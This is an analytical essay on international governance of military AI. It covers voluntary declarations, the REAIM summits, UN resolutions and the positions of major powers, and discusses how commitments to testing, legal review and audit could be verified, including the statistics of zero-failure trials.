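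The most ambitious argument for soft law is that a voluntary standard could acquire legal weight without a new treaty. Enough states would have to follow the standard for it to count as best practice. A government that disagreed could also point out that the Declaration expressly adds no legal obligations.

*CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), the draft text on autonomous weapons, includes some of the same practices. States would carry out legal reviews and repeat them after changes that significantly affect how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. The draft also lists testing and evaluation. Testing and legal review can therefore move towards binding rules, but it is hard to credit the voluntary texts for this. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I has required legal reviews since the 1970s. The December draft also encouraged states to exchange review practices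 two months before the Pathways did, so the treaty talks may have had some influence on REAIM.

### Whether earlier voluntary texts changed conduct

The Montreux Document of 2008 is probably the closest precedent. It covers private military and security companies, which sell armed guards, training and other services to governments. It restates states' legal duties towards these companies and adds good practices in areas such as licensing and oversight. According to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *The Montreux Document*, it creates no new obligations. Seventeen states initially supported it, including the United States, China, Iraq and Afghanistan, and the number later passed 50.

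Penel and Petersohn (2022), in *Commercial Military Actors and Civilian Victimization*, tested whether governments' involvement in the Montreux process was associated with better conduct. They combined a database of contracts for armed services with records of deliberate killings of civilians in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East. Their main model used 1,224 observations, each covering one country in one year, and controlled for civil war, type of government and other factors. They report that violence against civilians was 72% lower where these governments hired armed contractors.

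That figure needs some explanation. The model has one coefficient for hiring by the founding signatories in any year (0.9) and another for their hiring after 2005 (−1.31). To turn a coefficient into a ratio of violence, one raises the number e to its power. The second gives about 0.27, a fall of roughly 72%, so the headline figure compares these governments with their own earlier record. The first gives about 2.5, which means that their earlier contracts went with much more violence than the comparison cases. The two together give 0.66, or about a third less violence than the comparison cases. (A footnote in the manuscript gives 13% for the combined effect, which does not match the coefficients.)

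Even a reduction of a third would be large if the Montreux Document had caused it, but the study cannot show that it did. Penel and Petersohn count the signatories as committed from 2005, when discussions began, three years before the text existed. They also treat membership as a sign that a government was already satisfied with international rules. Two of the founding signatories, Angola and Sierra Leone, had hired foreign fighters during civil wars that ended in 2002. This might explain part of the drop, although the results were similar when the researchers excluded civil wars.

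DCAF, a Geneva centre that works on the governance of security forces, nevertheless summarised the study under the title *Joining the Montreux Document reduces the incidence of violence against civilians* (2022), which overstates the finding. DCAF also presents the result as evidence about implementing the document, whereas the study measured who signed it. Any comparison between endorsers and non-endorsers of the Declaration would be open to the same overstatement, since governments that already test their systems carefully have the least to lose by endorsing it.

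Montreux also has a gap that may be relevant to military AI. Robin van der Lugt, quoted in the Geneva Academy's *New publication examines the effects of private military and security companies*, notes that Montreux's designers had commercial markets in mind and that it does not address state-sponsored groups pursuing geopolitical aims. A voluntary text works best on those who care what its supporters think of them.

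Other voluntary texts have at least influenced official documents. *Informal international law-making* (2022) compares Montreux with the Safe Schools Declaration, a political commitment to protect education in war, and with the Tallinn Manual, in which experts set out how international law applies to cyber operations. France's armed forces ministry took independent experts' work into account in its 2019 paper on cyber operations, and called the second edition of the manual the most exhaustive work on the subject. This is evidence that soft law can shape what governments write, which is easier to change than how their forces behave.

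### Supporters who want more

Harjani supports REAIM but thinks the Blueprint will not advance the governance of military AI unless countries commit resources to it. A binding agreement may not come soon, if at all, so Harjani sees a need for norms strong enough to deter bad behaviour. The Blueprint had no institution to carry it out, so Harjani suggested working groups on particular issues, each led by one of the five countries then co-hosting REAIM, and funding from endorsing states to extend the Global Commission's mandate. Regular regional consultations could also continue, since many governments might prefer to fund a regional body they have more influence over.

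The Commission ended its work when it published its report, according to the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, which ran its secretariat. The Commission had recommended a permanent dialogue built around a yearly REAIM meeting, but the summits so far have been 17 to 19 months apart.

Harjani's regional plan would not be easy to carry out either. By January 2025, only three members of the Southeast Asian group ASEAN (Singapore, Brunei and the Philippines) had endorsed the Blueprint. ASEAN's members also prefer not to interfere in one another's internal affairs, and Harjani expects this to make cooperation on legal reviews difficult.

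## Objections from treaty supporters and from major powers outside

Harjani and the Global Commission want to strengthen the voluntary texts. Other critics reject the approach itself, for opposite reasons. Campaigners and governments that want binding law think the commitments constrain armed forces too little. The United States and Russia have opposed even modest joint work on military AI at the United Nations. China supports talks there but has not endorsed the last two REAIM texts.

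### The Geneva exchanges

Much of this argument took place around the two UN resolutions that the Netherlands and South Korea sponsored, 79/239 in 2024 and 80/58 in 2025. The General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved the second on 6 November 2025 by 163 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025). The full Assembly adopted it in December by 167 to 5, again with 5 abstentions. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, and Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025).

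The talks under Resolution 80/58 ran from 15 to 17 June 2026 and were open to researchers, campaigners and companies as well as states. Klare (2026) reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Participants reached no consensus on these but largely agreed to keep talking. According to Just Security, most states wanted a new UN process, and many favoured an open-ended working group, which any member state can join.

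### What treaty supporters find missing

The campaigners mainly object that governments are discussing ethics where they should be applying law. Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta, in *Human rights in the shadow of military exceptionalism*, argue that ethical principles can inform how armed forces develop and use AI but "cannot substitute for the application of law". Chantal Joris works for ARTICLE 19, a group that defends freedom of expression, and the other two work for Privacy International. All three worry that the many initiatives on "responsible" AI could make governments lose sight of their existing legal duties.

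The commitments are vaguely worded, so each state decides for itself what "appropriate" testing is. Mexico raised a related objection when it explained its vote on Resolution 80/58. It supported the resolution but said that states had never agreed what "responsible use" meant and that the sponsors seemed to have decided in advance. Mexico also saw an imbalance between countries that already use military AI and those that do not, since the first group would in effect write the standards.

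In its *Statement for Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), Privacy International asked states to demonstrate that every military AI system is lawful, necessary and proportionate, and to place each one under independent oversight. This is more demanding than the Declaration, under which the state's own defence personnel carry out the audits (measure F).

The sponsors reply that states have to reach agreement on meaning gradually. The Dutch delegate told the First Committee that some states were ready to move quickly while others were still working out national approaches, and that states should define the endpoint together. The Pathways give this reply some support because they are more specific than the Call to Action. Treaty language can also be vague, although a treaty gives other parties a legal basis for arguing about what its terms mean. Privacy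 International wants to ban weapons that do not allow "meaningful human control", but Egypt, which also wanted stronger wording, told the committee that states still had to define judgment, control and use clearly.

The same goes for enforcement, which the voluntary texts lack. Supporters can answer that humanitarian law binds endorsing states anyway, and that a treaty does not guarantee that anyone will check compliance. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is binding, yet its parties could not review its implementation at their November 2026 conference because of procedural disagreements, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). A treaty on military AI with no inspectors would also leave the test records inside defence ministries. But it would be harder to abandon, because a state normally has to give formal notice to leave a treaty, whereas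 the United States simply paused its work on the Declaration.

### Human rights law and companies

Joris and colleagues found that the legal discussion in Geneva centred on humanitarian law, and that speakers mentioned privacy and freedom of expression only in passing. They consider this a mistake because much of a military system's life cycle takes place outside battle. Armed forces research, buy and use software in peacetime, when human rights law plainly applies.

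Data is their main example. Military systems routinely rely on facial-recognition results, other biometric information and records of people's movements and communications that come from mass surveillance. Delegates mostly treated such data as a neutral technical input. This may matter little for software that marks armoured vehicles in drone video, but it matters a great deal for a program that identifies suspected fighters from their faces and phone records. Under measure F an auditor could find out where those records came from, but measure B, on keeping AI lawful, covers only how a state uses a system, not how it gathered the data. A state could therefore test and document such a program thoroughly even though it had violated the privacy of everyone in the training set.

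Sponsors of the UN resolutions can reply that Resolution 80/58 does recognise human rights law, and that stronger wording would lose them votes. The committee voted separately on 14 paragraphs, and the two that refer to human rights law drew the most abstentions, 12 and 11. India abstained on both but voted for the resolution as a whole. India's Permanent Mission to the UN stated in *India's Explanations of Vote* (2025) that India "does not accept obligations arising out of international human rights law in armed conflicts". The United States also rejected the references, and Iran thought it premature to conclude that human rights law fully applied to AI.

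This explains the cautious wording at the UN well, since sponsors there want as many votes as possible. It is a weaker excuse for the Declaration or REAIM, because governments choose whether to endorse those texts. At least 144 states voted for each of the two paragraphs, about three times as many as have endorsed the Pathways. The REAIM hosts could probably have asked for more on human rights without losing many supporters.

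The campaigners also complain about companies. Private firms supply the cloud computing, AI models and maintenance that armed forces depend on, yet Joris and colleagues report that the Geneva discussion focused almost entirely on states. Most of the large technology companies in the field did not actively take part. Privacy International wants companies to stop supplying AI for the use of force until states have agreed rules and safeguards. It also wants licences for military and government customers to include binding minimum standards on personal data.

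REAIM does better here than the UN because it brings companies to its summits, and the procurement clause in the Pathways gives ministries a way to impose tests on their suppliers. The campaigners also rely on soft law on this issue. They use the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights as their reference point, and Joris and colleagues describe those principles as a highly influential soft law instrument. If voluntary principles can influence companies, they might influence armies too, though armies don't risk losing customers as companies do.

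### The United States

The three large powers that did not endorse the Pathways take different positions at the UN.

| | Resolution 80/58 | June 2026 exchanges | Preferred setting for talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | against | absent | outside the UN |
| Russia | against | took part | UN Disarmament Commission, by consensus |
| China | for | took part | a new UN process |

The United States voted for the 2024 resolution and against its successor. The American delegate explained in November 2025 that the Trump administration would reject all efforts by the UN "to assert control over AI", arguing that letting the UN decide how AI develops would hold back innovation and amount to "a gross violation of national sovereignty". The delegate also called the United States "the gold standard" for using AI, and pointed out that its military was the first to publish a policy on autonomy in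 weapons and to adopt ethical principles for AI. The delegate did not mention the Declaration, which the United States had launched less than three years earlier.

This objection is serious because a government answers to its own voters for the safety of its soldiers, and a country with advanced military AI has more to lose from joint rules than a country with none. The United States also fears that Resolution 80/58 could start a path towards "a global governance regime", and supporters hope for something close to that. The Global Commission argues that best practices can acquire legal weight, and HCSS, the think tank that ran the Commission's secretariat, described the expected resolution as a possible step towards "the gradual institutionalisation of norms". The Dutch delegate gave an assurance that the sponsors presume no fixed endpoint, but this would not reassure a government that dislikes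 several of the possible endpoints.

However, the resolution did very little. Its main new element was a three-day meeting that the UN secretariat expected to cost about $78,000, mostly for conference services. No state had to accept any conclusions the meeting reached.

The sovereignty argument also fails to explain what happened at A Coruña. The American delegate had said that the United States welcomed engagement with other nations outside the UN, which REAIM offers. The Pathways are a non-binding invitation, and in most respects they are less demanding than the Declaration that the United States wrote. Just Security notes that Washington has not rejected REAIM in the way it has rejected a UN role. Relations with Europe, which some participants blamed for other governments' caution, may be part of the explanation.

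The American position at the UN has since hardened. Earlier in 2026, the United States opposed an agenda item on emerging technologies at the UN Disarmament Commission, where all member states develop recommendations by consensus, after which the Commission could meet only informally. At the Security Council that September, the American representative firmly opposed global governance of AI and handing responsibility to international organisations, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026), a Russian report. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, links the change to President Trump's aim of "global dominance" in AI. That seems a better explanation than the wording of the resolutions, since they were so similar.

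### Russia

Russia voted against both resolutions. Its delegate told the First Committee that the sponsors were promoting an exclusively Western approach, built on a concept of "responsible use" that humanitarian law does not contain and states have not agreed on. Russia objected to the references to REAIM, which it considered not inclusive, and to human rights law, as well as to the emphasis on the risks of AI and the role for campaigners and companies. It also argued that AI can make weapons more effective and reduce errors and miscalculation. In Geneva the following June, Russia called the REAIM process "destructive" and said a narrow group of countries was trying to impose ready-made solutions on everyone else.

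Some of these objections are fair. The REAIM hosts did not invite Russia, so they cannot present the summits' conclusions as the view of all military powers. The complaint about "responsible use" is close to Mexico's, and Belarus and Iran also criticised unclear terms. But the criticism of REAIM attracted little support in the committee, which voted 146 to 0, with 10 abstentions, to keep a preamble paragraph that Russia had singled out for promoting the summits. Russia had announced that it would abstain on that paragraph.

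An invitation would probably not have changed Russia's position much. Russia says it does not object to a dialogue on military AI as long as all the major powers take part and decisions require consensus, which would give each of them a veto. It proposed the UN Disarmament Commission as the venue, knowing that the United States would probably object. Klare reports that the Russian representative in Geneva was adamantly opposed to any binding measures. Russia's UN ambassador has said that Russia sees no reason for additional restrictions on military AI, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026).

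Russia's claim that AI reduces errors strengthens the case for testing. Only careful tests of a targeting program, or good records of its use, could show whether it makes fewer mistakes than the officers it assists. Russia could commit to such testing or record-keeping without accepting any limit on its weapons.

### China

China's record is the hardest to interpret. It endorsed the Call to Action in 2023 but not the Declaration, the Blueprint or the Pathways. It voted for Resolution 80/58, took part in the Geneva exchanges and supported a new UN process. It also says it favours a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons. In Geneva, China and Russia both criticised the United States, which was absent. China's criticism was that the US oversees its AI companies weakly. At the Security Council in September 2026, China called for restrictions on AI and close cooperation on security.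 According to CNews, its ambassador, Fu Cong, said the opposing position would help certain major powers keep their technological lead through monopoly and "digital hegemony".

China may have declined to endorse the Blueprint and the Pathways because it prefers the UN, where it has more influence over the agenda than at a summit run by American allies. The Blueprint's clause on human control over nuclear weapons is a less likely reason, since the Pathways have no such clause and China did not endorse them either. The only REAIM text China did endorse contains no commitment to testing, which may also be relevant.

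According to Just Security, China, as a major military power with advanced AI, is likely to be cautious about anything that would constrain its current advantages, whatever its public position. Supporting a UN process commits China to little while the process is years from producing rules. China may still be sincere, and its support matters because a UN process that included it would be much harder to dismiss as a Western project.

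### Is it a prisoner's dilemma?

At A Coruña the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described governments' position as a "prisoner's dilemma". According to Reuters, he meant that they wanted responsible restrictions but did not want to limit themselves compared with their adversaries. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but if both defect, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

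The texts concern testing, legal review and records, and limit no capability. The Pathways would create a prisoner's dilemma only if a state that kept its commitments lost something a rival could exploit. An army that tests its vehicle-marking software and learns that it fails in snow benefits whether or not the enemy tests its own. This kind of testing therefore poses no dilemma, because cooperating is the better choice whatever the rival does.

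The comparison works better in a few places. Testing takes time, and an army at war may prefer a poorly tested system now to a well-tested one next year. Publishing test results could help an enemy, and a legal review might rule out a weapon that a rival goes on to use. The comparison fits the binding proposals best. Privacy International's proposed moratorium on AI for the use of force, including software that only advises commanders, would remove something armed forces value, and a state that observed it alone could be at a real disadvantage.

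The comparison also leaves out armies' uneven incentives to test. Armies have good reasons of their own to measure how many enemy vehicles a program misses, but weaker reasons to measure how often it mistakes a farmer's truck for a military one, because other people suffer most of the harm from that error. A commitment is most useful where self-interest would lead an army to test too little, as it would even in a country with no rivals. A government's refusal to endorse the Pathways is also weak evidence that it fears falling behind, since endorsing them would have required so little of it.

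### The decisions of autumn 2026

The remaining objection from treaty supporters is that voluntary texts may replace a treaty. Governments under pressure to act can endorse a declaration, attend a summit and say they are dealing with the problem. REAIM's origin gives the objection some support, since the Dutch parliament asked its government to work on a treaty, but the first summit ended with the voluntary Call to Action. If the objection were right, support for binding rules would probably weaken as the voluntary texts spread.

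So far the Declaration has not reduced support for a treaty. In the First Committee, 156 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons in 2025, according to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty. The number rose to 163 in October 2026, according to the coalition's *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The International Committee of the Red Cross described the 2026 vote as a call to negotiate an instrument. Ireland endorsed the Declaration in 2023 and still joined Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama in proposing treaty negotiations in November 2026.

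That proposal failed at the review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in Geneva, which ran overnight into 21 November. The convention works by consensus, so a single objection was enough to block the proposal. Most countries supported a binding agreement, but Russia and the United States opposed one, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which cites the Swiss broadcaster RTS. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a summary of a Guardian report, puts more of the blame on Russia.

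Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument over two years. A group of governmental experts will also recommend whether it should be legally binding. Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding instrument was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch said it did not set out the steps needed to adopt new rules as the technology advances. Frederico Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador, blamed the pace of diplomacy, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

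This outcome counts against the simplest version of the objection, because the main opponents of a binding mandate were not using REAIM as an excuse. Russia has never endorsed a REAIM text, and the United States had already stepped back from both REAIM and its own Declaration. Both would almost certainly have opposed a treaty even without the voluntary texts.

A narrower objection, that respectable voluntary texts make it easier to defend a non-binding result as normal, is harder to dismiss. The parties to a binding convention have now accepted that ten years of expert talks on autonomous weapons might end in a document with no legal force. There is no direct evidence that REAIM influenced that decision, but treaty supporters have reason to watch whether governments cite the Pathways as proof that a non-binding instrument would be enough.

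*UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (2026), from the Korean Culture and Information Service, reports that the UN adopted the Korean-Dutch resolution on military AI for a third consecutive year. It also mentions a "structured dialogue", which is probably the next stage after the June exchanges. The First Committee would have approved the resolution first, as the full Assembly normally votes in December. Russia pursued a separate resolution on AI and development in the Second Committee, which handles economic matters. The committee approved it on 24 November by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions, and China voted in favour. The resolution expressly excludes military uses.

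Governments interested in military AI will have the new UN dialogue, the talks on autonomous weapons and the Nairobi REAIM summit to attend in 2027. Just Security had already warned in the summer of "process fatigue", because states of all sizes struggle to take part properly in so many working groups. The burden falls most heavily on small foreign ministries, which may have to send the same one or two people to every meeting. Many of them represent countries that want a treaty, so the most practical harm the voluntary process could do to their cause may be to take up their diplomats' time.

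## Can anyone check whether a commitment has been met?

Whether the rules on military AI become a treaty or stay voluntary, defence ministries and their suppliers hold the records that would show compliance. None of the four texts creates a reporting format, an inspector or a deadline. The omission was deliberate for audit, since the Declaration's audit clause is meant for a state's own personnel, as Steene and Jenks explain. A state that keeps its commitments will still produce evidence of doing so, so the practical issue is who could see that evidence and what they could conclude from it.

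### The evidence and who holds it

| Commitment | Evidence that would show compliance | Who holds it | Who may see it under the texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | A written statement of the system's use; the test plan; the number of trials, the failures and the conditions; repeat tests after updates | The office buying the system, the testers and the supplier | No rule; endorsing states release "appropriate information" |
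| Legal review | A dated review that names the weapon, the uses considered and the test results the lawyers relied on | The ministry's lawyers | No rule; the Pathways invite states to share methods, not reviews |
| Audit | Data sources, design records, change logs and records of use; a contract that gives the ministry access to them | The supplier and the office buying the system | The state's own "relevant defense personnel" |

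In the United States, a programme buying a targeting system would set out its tests mainly in its Test Strategy and related plans, according to a scenario in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026). *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) assigns responsibilities for operational testing (trials under realistic conditions) of AI-enabled systems. So at least in the American case, it is fairly clear where to look. But a plan shows only what the testers meant to do, so anyone checking measure I of the Declaration, on testing, would also need the results.

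Legal review depends on those results too, because a lawyer cannot judge whether an army can lawfully use a targeting program without knowing how often it mistakes civilian vehicles for military ones. For this reason, *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), from the American think tank CNAS, recommends that states design their testing requirements to support legal reviews. Governments rarely publish their reviews, so outsiders usually cannot tell whether the lawyers had the test results.

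Measure F, the audit clause, calls for systems that defence personnel can audit, so a state could satisfy it without auditing anything. The best evidence of compliance would be a contract giving the ministry the right to inspect the supplier's data and design records. Without one, the ministry may know as little about the system as everyone else. According to *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), corporate secrecy shields developers from scrutiny, and military classification hides how armed forces use their products.

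### How much a clean test proves

Suppose a checker did get to see the results, and that they were perfect. Testers showed the software that marks armoured vehicles in drone video n pictures of farm trucks, and it never marked a truck as an armoured vehicle. Let p be the true chance that it gets a truck wrong. If the trials are independent, the chance of n correct answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The testers want to rule out any value of p so high that a clean run would have been unlikely. By convention "unlikely" means 5% or less, so they rule out every p for which

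(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

Taking logarithms at the boundary gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n trials without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

The exact formula requires 299 trials without a failure to support a claim that the failure rate is under 1%, and 2,995 for under 0.1%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the same figures for safety tests of AI models. The method is old, and the arithmetic does not depend on what the software does. Mechanical and electrical engineers routinely use it to demonstrate reliability, according to *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024).

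If the software classifies 10,000 farm trucks during a campaign, a 1% failure rate means it wrongly marks about 100 of them as armoured vehicles, and a 0.1% rate means about 10. An army that ran 299 trials and one that ran 2,995 could both describe their testing as "appropriate and rigorous" without contradicting anything in the Declaration.

Kaur offers a way to choose how many clean trials to require. The decision-maker first states how much worse it would be to field an unsafe system than to delay a safe one, and how likely the system seemed to be unsafe before the test. If fielding an unsafe system is 100 times worse and the odds were even, the clean run has to shift those odds a hundredfold. Telling a failure rate of 1% from one of 0.5% to that standard takes 915 clean trials, and telling 0.1% from 0.05% takes 9,204. This fits Steene and Jenks's view that testing should be stricter where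 failures would do more harm, and it adds a figure that other people can dispute.

A clean run can also mislead because it may be partly luck. Software that wrongly marks one truck in 200 would still get through 299 trials without an error about 22% of the time. Its error rate is under 1%, but a ministry might easily take the clean run to mean that the software never makes this mistake. If one error does occur, the testers need 473 trials rather than 299 to support "under 1%".

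Selective reporting is a bigger problem for anyone checking from outside. A supplier whose software fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of getting through 299 trials without a failure. If the supplier runs the test five times with new pictures and reports only the best run, its chance of reporting no failures rises to about 22%. An auditor would therefore need the record of every test, including the abandoned ones. Kaur recommends that developers register their test criteria in advance, partly to prevent this sort of adjustment.

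The trials also have to be independent. Pictures from the same drone flight share the same light, ground and camera angle, so ten pictures from one flight give testers less information than ten from separate flights. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials in each group and ρ measures how alike they are. With 300 pictures from 30 flights and a modest ρ of 0.1, the test is equivalent to about 158 independent trials, and the bound rises from 1% to about 1.9%. Kaur treats the correction as an approximation, but there is no doubt that it raises the bound.

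Most importantly, the bound covers only conditions like those in the test. Kaur shows that without some reason to think the test resembles real use, a clean result puts no limit on the failure rate in the field. Three thousand clean trials over a desert in daylight, for example, do not limit the failure rate over snow. The bound also covers only the kind of error tested. Trials on pictures of trucks bound the rate of false marks, but bounding the rate of missed tanks requires trials on pictures of tanks. A published figure of "under 0.1%" is of little use unless the ministry also says which error it counted and under what conditions.

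### What testers say they cannot establish

According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. The reasons include unpredictable outputs, sensitivity to small changes in the input and the opacity of some models. These make it harder to generalise from particular tests, as anyone claiming compliance must do.

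The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) estimates that the factors an autonomous system may meet, such as weather, terrain, bystanders and enemy action, can combine in billions to trillions of ways. Three thousand trials can cover only a tiny share of these combinations, so the choice of trials matters a great deal. Soldiers also find new uses for their equipment. The guidebook gives the example of the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb built to destroy static targets such as buildings, which crews later learned to use against moving vehicles. Measure I covers testing only within a system's well-defined uses, and a new use may arise in the field long after the testers have finished.

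*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) describes a method that puts an upper limit on the chance that the next input will reveal a kind of failure the testers have not yet seen, and updates the limit as results come in. Testing stops when the limit falls below a threshold fixed in advance, which would give a ministry a defensible reason for stopping when it did. But the basic version assumes that all inputs come independently from one distribution, so it does not remove the problem of snow.

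A failure rate of 0.1% offers little comfort if an enemy can find the one paint pattern in a thousand that confuses the software and put it on every tank. The guidebook on autonomous systems accordingly lists manipulated inputs among the risks of machine learning and recommends adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the system fail. Kaur points out that an expert who makes a hundred attempts, each building on the last, has run only one trial. A report that testers could not break a system may therefore be much weaker evidence than it sounds.

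For a system that keeps learning in service, test results provide "only a snapshot", according to a Department of Defense guidebook. The guidebook gives the example of a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces. The change might be barely perceptible, but it would affect how the vehicle crosses any brown ground. Systems that keep learning can also forget rare but important lessons from their original training.

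A system can change in this way even if nobody updates it. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 documented testing practices for how well they suit agentic AI, meaning systems that pursue a goal through many steps and choose their own tools and sources. In one of its scenarios, a system maintains a picture of ships at sea and carries its own inferences from one watch to the next. Those inferences affect what it does later, but the software version stays the same, so nothing in current practice prompts a new test. The test record would look complete even though the system no longer behaved as it did when tested.

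The Department of Defense's testers consider their measures of how people and autonomous systems work together neither comprehensive nor mature. This matters for the vehicle-marking software, whose safety depends on an analyst checking each mark. Richard and colleagues note that approval rates rise when a system becomes more reliable and also when approval becomes a habit. A log in which the analyst accepted 99% of the marks could mean that the software is excellent or that the analyst has stopped checking. The researchers recommend recording rejections and the reasons for them, which would give an auditor evidence to examine.

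Richard and colleagues describe a sound case for a system as claims, evidence and an argument that connects the two, and they find that the argument is the weak part for agentic systems. Test results can meet the requirements of the process and still fail to show how the system will behave in the field. Richard and colleagues still think that testers can support narrower claims, such as that a system stays within stated limits on one type of mission, and that the evidence should have an expiry date. Jin and Kapusta (2025) propose a similar claims-based framework for the Pentagon, intended to speed up fielding without overlooking critical risks.

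The review by Richard and colleagues is limited because it covers mainly public American, British and NATO material and infers the problems from how the systems work, without field trials. Still, its advice would help outside checkers as well as testers. Nobody can really show that "we tested it rigorously" is false, so a checker learns much more from a dated claim about one use, one kind of error and one set of conditions, which could turn out to be wrong.

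### Proposals and the secrecy objection

The CNAS recommendations came out of nearly two years of unofficial talks among American, Chinese, Indian and European experts. They include publishing parts of each state's testing process and considering which practices could become binding and how to enforce them. The recommendations don't bind any government, but they suggest that experts from rival states can agree on what good testing looks like.

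Secrecy is a strong reason not to publish test results, which could help an enemy, but a much weaker reason not to publish the standard. If a ministry announced that it required a false-mark rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence for any software that suggests targets, an enemy would learn almost nothing about a particular system. Outsiders could then judge whether the ministry's idea of "rigorous" was serious, although they still could not tell whether a given system had met the standard.

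The Pathways call for incident reports but do not specify who should receive them. There is no comprehensive international registry of AI incidents, according to the Carnegie Council's *Soft Law in International AI Governance*. *Capacity-Building as Risk-Reduction Infrastructure for Military AI* (Argüello, 2026) proposes report templates, national contact points and agreed channels for telling other states about serious failures. A Canadian policy brief, *Trust by Design?* (2025), calls for states, notably the United States and China, to notify each other of incidents.

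Reporting a malfunction can show a rival what to exploit, but a state may still prefer to report it. If its drone strays across a border and fires, the other side already knows that something happened, and the state has a strong interest in convincing it that this was an accident. Incident reporting therefore seems most likely to work between armed forces that fear escalation. It would probably work less well for civilian victims, such as people in a farm truck wrongly marked as a target, because no rival power expects an explanation.

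The Pathways already invite states to exchange legal review methods. Argüello, who runs a foundation concerned with nuclear risks, compares this to peer review in the nuclear field, where states and plant operators have helped one another improve safety without necessarily disclosing sensitive information. Governments have an obvious reason to keep a completed legal review secret, because it describes what a weapon can do, but they have little reason to keep the method secret. However, a good method does not prove that anyone followed it. A ministry could also report each year how many reviews it carried out and in how many its lawyers rejected or restricted a system, which would reveal little about any one weapon.

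Argüello suggests model clauses for procurement contracts and five questions to answer before signing, including who controls updates and remote access, and what logs, test results and testing access the buyer will have. Companies may object that this exposes trade secrets. A ministry can then refuse to buy, although a small country with few alternative suppliers may not be able to.

These clauses help with checking because many states buy their military AI abroad. An importing state is outside the exporter's defence establishment, but it can withhold payment and has a direct interest in whether the product works. It is also harder for an exporter to plead secrecy about a system it is willing to hand over. The public would still not see the evidence, but a government other than the maker's own would have examined it. The loss of the Declaration's sentence on exports therefore looks like a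 missed opportunity.

Arms control inspections are a poor model for checking commitments on military AI. Under the INF Treaty, which banned a class of American and Soviet missiles, inspectors used radiation detectors to tell missile types apart by their neutron signatures. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts this with AI, for which no comparable measurement can detect harmful behaviour in advance. Someone inspecting a state's AI testing would mostly be reading documents that the state itself had written.

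Work on verifying possible treaties about advanced AI suggests some ways round this. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) emphasises whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff, and suggests that AI systems could one day review code for compliance without leaking it. The secrecy objection is strongest for whistleblowing and interviews, since an employee who described a classified targeting system to foreign inspectors would probably be committing a crime.

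These commitments also need less inspection than arms control agreements do. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), states may refuse to limit their own AI if they cannot trust others to do the same. That concern applies to bans and caps but hardly to testing, so these commitments can survive without the intrusive checks a ban would need.

### What would settle the dispute

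Much of the disagreement rests on the claim that a state cannot show outsiders it has tested a system properly without helping its enemies. Governments could test this claim. Two endorsing allies, say Britain and the Netherlands, could each pick a system and give the other its defined use, the number of trials, the failures and a list of conditions with the sensitive ones removed. Each side's testers would then try to judge whether the other had met measures H and I. They could start with logistics software and move on to a system that helps choose targets.

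If the testers could reach a judgment from the edited record, the secrecy objection would be much weaker, at least between allies. That would not show that the method works between rivals, which have a much greater incentive to edit the record. If the testers could not reach a judgment, treaty supporters would have to explain how inspectors from less friendly states would do any better.

The case for leaving audit to a state's own personnel would be much stronger if governments could point to systems that their auditors or lawyers had delayed, restricted or stopped. A ministry that has reviewed dozens of AI systems and never required a change to one may have excellent suppliers, but its reviews are more likely a formality.

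Some of the dispute would remain after that, because the sides want the checks for different reasons. A good internal audit can satisfy an official who mainly wants equipment that works. Campaigners who want to protect the people the equipment is used against have less reason to accept an army's own account, however good its statistics.

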